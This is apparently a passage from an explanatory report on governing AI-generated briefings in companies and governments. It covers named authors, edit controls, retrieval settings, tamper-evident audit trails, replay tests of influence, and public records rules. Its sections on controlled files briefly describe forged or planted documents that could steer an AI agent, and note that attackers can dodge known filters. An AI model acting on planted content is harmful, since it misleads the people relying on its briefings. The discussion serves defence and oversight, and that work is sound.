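Departments with conflicting interests can still leave out the same important fact. If a third supplier were better than both bidders but needed months of checks, operations might leave it out to avoid a delay and finance to avoid the extra work. The second memo also takes staff time and gives another department a reason to lobby, so it makes little sense for small purchases.

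### Named authors and controlled files

A reader can correct for a department's usual slant only if she knows which department wrote the document. Each document could therefore state who wrote it, who supplied the figures, whether an AI drafted it and which interests the author has declared. The software should attach these details to every passage, because a search may return a passage without the first page, where the author is named. Someone outside the competing departments, such as the company secretary, could keep a register of the declared interests.

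Controls on editing matter most when an agent acts on a file, because the agent might send a contract before anyone questions a forged note. A company could record each department's position in a register that only the head of that department can change. The agent would take finance's position only from this register, so a forged note in a shared folder would have no effect.

Organizations could require a second person to approve every change to the instructions that agents follow, such as the runbooks Patel and colleagues tested. These instructions also need an owner and an expiry date. An expiry date would have stopped agents at Anthropic from sending merchandise requests to an employee whose job had changed.

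The trade department's trial used a stricter form of isolation, in which only the person who uploaded a document to Redbox could search it. This made it hard for a colleague to plant a file, but it also meant an official could not find a dissent that nobody had sent them. The department was planning shared stores for small groups, which would help officials find dissents but bring back some of the risk of planted files.

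Every limit on editing increases the influence of the people who can still edit. If only operations may change the page on approved suppliers, finance has to ask operations to correct an error there.

### Who controls the AI reader's settings

The rival claim from the beginning was that power goes to whoever configures the AI reader. Five kinds of settings could change the supplier briefing:

| Setting | Possible effect on the briefing | A control on changes |
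|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | It opens with the recommendation, or with the strongest objection | The executive approves them, and every department can read them |
| Sources | The search skips finance's folders | Each department can see which of its folders the search covers |
| Search limits | A cut-off of 0.65 excludes the loan passage, and 0.55 admits it | The IT team tests new limits on past decisions |
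| Summary format | A heading for risks gives the loan a place | Departments comment before it changes |
| Model | Another model selects other facts | The IT team compares both models on past decisions |

The choice of sources can affect what an AI review finds. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn had to search its files for documents relevant to the plaintiffs' claims. According to *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate*, a blog post from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, LinkedIn first ran 25 search strings and gave only the matching files to an AI review tool. The plaintiffs objected that relevant files that matched none of the strings would never reach the AI. The court allowed the method and refused to order an audit of the AI based on speculation.

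When search strings select the files an AI reads, the two steps together miss more relevant files than either does alone. If the search catches 80% of the relevant files and the AI recognizes 90% of those, the process finds only 72% of all relevant files, although a test of the AI by itself would show 90%.

As the post's title suggests, it is best to secure a right to inspect such a system before a dispute. In another case, *Cerebras*, the parties had agreed to tell each other if they planned to combine filters. The finance department would similarly do better to get access to the settings now. If it waits until a briefing has omitted its note, it may have no evidence that the settings were the reason.

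The people who configure a system are not always easy to identify. The trade department's Redbox team included contractors from outside firms, and its choices affected what every user's search returned. DSIT released a new version of its Redbox more than once a week, so two officials who asked the same question a week apart could have been using different versions. In the California case, the recording started because an account was connected to a calendar, and apparently none of the participants had intended that.

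Still, changing a setting is an imprecise way to influence one decision. The IT team may not know which suppliers are bidding, and a search limit that hides Supplier A's loan today might hide a weakness in operations' competitor next month. The team also has less to gain from the outcome than the two departments do. It has the most power if it can change a setting just before a particular briefing and restore it afterwards, which a dated record of every change would expose.

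In ordinary cases, the settings determine how large an advantage an author can gain, and authors then compete for it. For example, limiting how many passages the AI can use from each document would reduce the advantage of a 40-page memo, but the operations team might respond by splitting the memo into ten files.

Publishing the assistant's instructions would probably help honest authors more than it would help the head of operations. His department could write to suit them, but he can already learn a lot by testing drafts on the assistant, which finance may not have thought to do. Filters for forged or planted documents are an exception, since an attacker who knows exactly what they look for can avoid it.

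### An audit trail for the supplier decision

An audit trail is a record that lets someone later reconstruct what the system read, what it wrote and what people decided. Suppose the search returned five passages from operations and none from finance, and the executive approved Supplier A. A complete record might contain the following:

| Field | Entry for the supplier decision |
|---|---|
| Documents available | A list of 212 files, including the finance note but not the engineer's test log |
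| Passages retrieved | Five from the operations memo, scoring 0.77 to 0.86; the closest rejected passage was finance's preference for Supplier B, at 0.75 |
| Versions and authors | Operations memo, version 4, last changed by the head of operations on October 9; finance note, version 1, by the finance director |
| Instructions | The executive's question, and the standing instructions as the IT team left them on September 2 |
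| Model | Its name, exact version and settings |
| Summary | The full text that the model produced |
| Edits | Her assistant cut one sentence about delivery dates |
| What she opened | The first page of the operations memo |
| Decision | Supplier A, approved on October 12 because of reliable motors and a lower price |

With this record, an investigator could find the failure in minutes. The finance note was in the store, but the search ranked it just below the limit, so the model never received it. The objection was therefore lost in the search, not in the model's summary or the assistant's edit. Without the entry for rejected passages, the investigator would know that the note was missing from the briefing but not that it had narrowly missed the limit.

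The list of available files also shows that the test log wasn't among them, but an investigator would notice this only if they knew the log existed. The list can't show whether someone kept the log out on purpose.

The record has to keep old versions of the documents. If operations corrects its memo in November and the record keeps only the latest text, a reader in May will think the executive saw the corrected version.

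Someone could also alter the record itself. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that ordinary logs capture an agent's steps without difficulty, but that a company may have trouble proving six months later that nobody has changed them. One common solution is to give each entry a digital fingerprint that depends on the previous one. If *H* is a function that turns any text into a short, practically unique code, the fingerprint of entry *t* is

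*h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

Changing the October entry would change its fingerprint and those of all later entries. If an outside auditor keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint, even the IT team can't rewrite the history unnoticed. This protects an entry only after someone has made it, so it doesn't correct an author's name that was false when entered.

### Replaying the decision

With a complete record, the company can also measure an author's influence. It runs the system again with the same question, model and settings but without that author's documents, and compares the results. The executive already knows the case, so a language model or managers who weren't involved would have to read each new briefing and make the decision instead.

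The total variation distance, used earlier for summaries, can measure the author's influence by comparing how often each option wins with and without that author's documents. With invented results from 100 runs of each version, the supplier decision might look like this:

| Version | Supplier A | Supplier B | Ask for more | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | |
| The same again | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
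| Without finance's note | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Without operations' documents | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 40 passages instead of five | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The second row shows the random variation between identical runs. Removing finance's note changed the briefing no more than that, so finance had no measurable influence on it, although its warning was correct. Operations had a great deal of influence. The last row shows the effect of raising the passage limit from five to 40, which was enough to include the loan passage, ranked 31st. In this case, the person who chose the limit of five affected the outcome more than the finance director did.

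A high score doesn't show that an author did anything wrong, because a sensible decision should depend on the results of operations' motor tests. To separate evidence from presentation, someone with no stake in the choice could replace the memo with a plain list of its facts. The difference between the two versions would measure what operations gained from the memo's wording, order and repetition.

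Removing an author's documents also frees places in the search results. Without the operations memo, finance's passages move up, so the 0.50 combines the effect of what operations wrote with the effect of crowding finance out. Leaving the five places empty would isolate the effect of what operations wrote.

The test can also miss influence that two authors share. Suppose the sales department's slides repeat operations' claim that the motors are reliable. Removing either source alone may change nothing, because the other still makes the claim, while removing both changes the decision by 0.30. Game theory offers a way to divide the credit, the Shapley value, which averages an author's effect over every order in which the authors could be added. Each source adds 0.30 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets

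½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0 = 0.15

If sales copied the claim from operations, however, all of the influence belongs to operations, and only the history of the slides would show this. The computation the method needs also grows quickly with the number of authors. Ten authors form 1,024 possible combinations, and each needs many runs.

A replay cannot detect influence gained by withholding information. If operations kept the test log out of the files, removing the department's documents won't bring the log back. The replay also doesn't cover what the head of operations told the executive over lunch, or how he persuaded her to ask which supplier makes better motors instead of which is more likely to survive. It has to be run while the same model is still available, because results from a newer one describe a different system.

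### What governments and workplace tools record

The British government publishes algorithmic transparency records, standard forms in which departments describe their automated tools. The two Redbox records name the models, the people responsible and the main risks, and both link to public source code. They describe a tool rather than any decision made with it, so a reader can learn that the trade department chose a threshold of 0.65 but not which passages that threshold excluded from a particular briefing. The records can also go out of date quickly: the trade department's appeared in October 2025, with figures from a trial that had been due to end in March.

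The trade department kept a copy of every interaction in its logs and let only approved staff with a valid reason see them, while DSIT stored data for 30 days and did not let even administrators see it. DSIT's design gave officials more privacy, but after a month nobody could have reconstructed what a minister's adviser had read.

In the United States, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains when federal agencies must keep AI inputs, outputs and audit trails. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) reports that no single rule covers every case. The news site FedScoop reports that agencies must consider how staff created, kept and used the material, and that use for "personal convenience" falls outside the retention rules.

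That exception could matter a great deal for briefings. If an official asks an AI for a summary, reads it alone and then decides, the summary may look like a personal aid even though it determined the outcome. An agency that wants to be able to reconstruct its decisions would need to keep such summaries even if they don't count as federal records.

Australian guidance comes closer to this by considering how people use an output. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* recommends choosing which outputs, prompts and sources to keep according to risk, and warns that AI systems generally lack proper recordkeeping functions. RIMPA (2025) describes an update under which agencies must review and keep outputs that inform decisions, but may destroy some automated summaries as low-value. The same half-page summary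 could fall into either category, depending on whether an executive relied on it. The New Zealand Government's *Records management for AI* lists the AI summary of an internal meeting among the records a team may need to keep.

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed logging rules, but they don't apply yet and won't cover most office summaries. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor how the system works. The article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results, only for certain biometric systems. An AI reader's log could meet the general requirement without listing the passages that the search rejected.

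The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use such systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. If the company kept a log from October for only six months, it could delete the log in April, a month after the loan fell due and perhaps before the first late delivery.

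Lawmakers postponed these rules in 2026. The law firm Garrigues, in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, reports that the amendment appeared on July 24, just before the original deadline of August 2. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems in listed sensitive areas and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, and by October only one had appeared, on quality management.

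*High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the eight sensitive areas, which include employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Choosing a motor supplier for kitchen appliances isn't among them. An AI that helped to evaluate employees, as Salesforce's did, would be more likely to count as high-risk if a company used it in Europe. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples for borderline cases.

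Many companies already keep part of an audit trail, though no law requires them to. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, describes how Microsoft's Purview software logs every Copilot interaction and copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. OpenAI's work logs also record prompts and agents' responses. Prompts and answers show what the executive asked and the briefing she received, but they don't by themselves show which passages the search rejected or what she opened afterwards.

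### Surveillance, legal exposure and unread logs

A log of a decision also records the people who made it. The trade department acknowledged that the type, tone and content of someone's interactions with Redbox might identify them. Illingworth knows of no employer shown to have disciplined someone for what they typed into a company's AI tool, but describes a related case at the telecoms company BT. After a single report of misuse, BT managers reviewed three months of Teams messages and dismissed two people. Both won claims for unfair dismissal, with awards of £26,396 and £31,553.

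Fear of such reviews could make the record less useful. An official who wonders whether a minister's favourite project will fail might not ask an AI that saves every prompt. If the system also records which files the executive opens, she might open each for two seconds to appear diligent. Or she might avoid the finance note, because reading a warning and then ignoring it looks worse than never having seen it.

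The British government consulted on workplace monitoring until September 30, 2026. Illingworth lists the options as a statutory code of practice, a duty to consult unions before introducing monitoring technology, or guidance without legal force. A company could reduce the risk now by keeping full logs only for registered decisions, using them only to review those decisions, and recording everyone who looks at the logs.

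The law firm Clifford Chance, in *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026), notes that British companies must keep board minutes for at least ten years and that AI transcripts or summaries might count as records too. If they do, an inaccurate transcript could cause problems for that long. The Mondaq article warns that companies may have to disclose transcripts and summaries in an investigation or lawsuit, and that sharing them automatically can destroy confidentiality and sometimes legal privilege, the right to keep legal advice secret.

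Consent is another problem. The class action *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025) accuses Otter of recording people's conversations without their prior consent. Otter faces this allegation partly because its product joins meetings that include people who never signed up for it. A company that records supplier negotiations would also be recording outsiders.

Companies still need some records despite these risks. If Supplier A goes bankrupt, a company without records can't show that its executive acted reasonably or find out why the warning never reached her. Approved minutes and the nine fields for major decisions would preserve most of the useful evidence without a transcript of every conversation.

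Records also have no effect if nobody reads them. If a company produces 2,000 briefings a month, reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take 333 hours, while reviewing a random sample of 40 would take under seven. If 10% of the briefings leave out an important objection, the sample has a 98.5% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% do, the chance is only 33%, so rare failures would take several months to find.

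User ratings can't replace this review. DSIT asked users to rate each Redbox answer from one to five stars, and its developers examined the ratings every month. Ratings can reveal confusing or obviously wrong answers, but an executive who has never heard of the loan may give five stars to a briefing that omits it. The reviewer has to compare the briefing with the documents, and should work for neither the competing departments nor the IT team.
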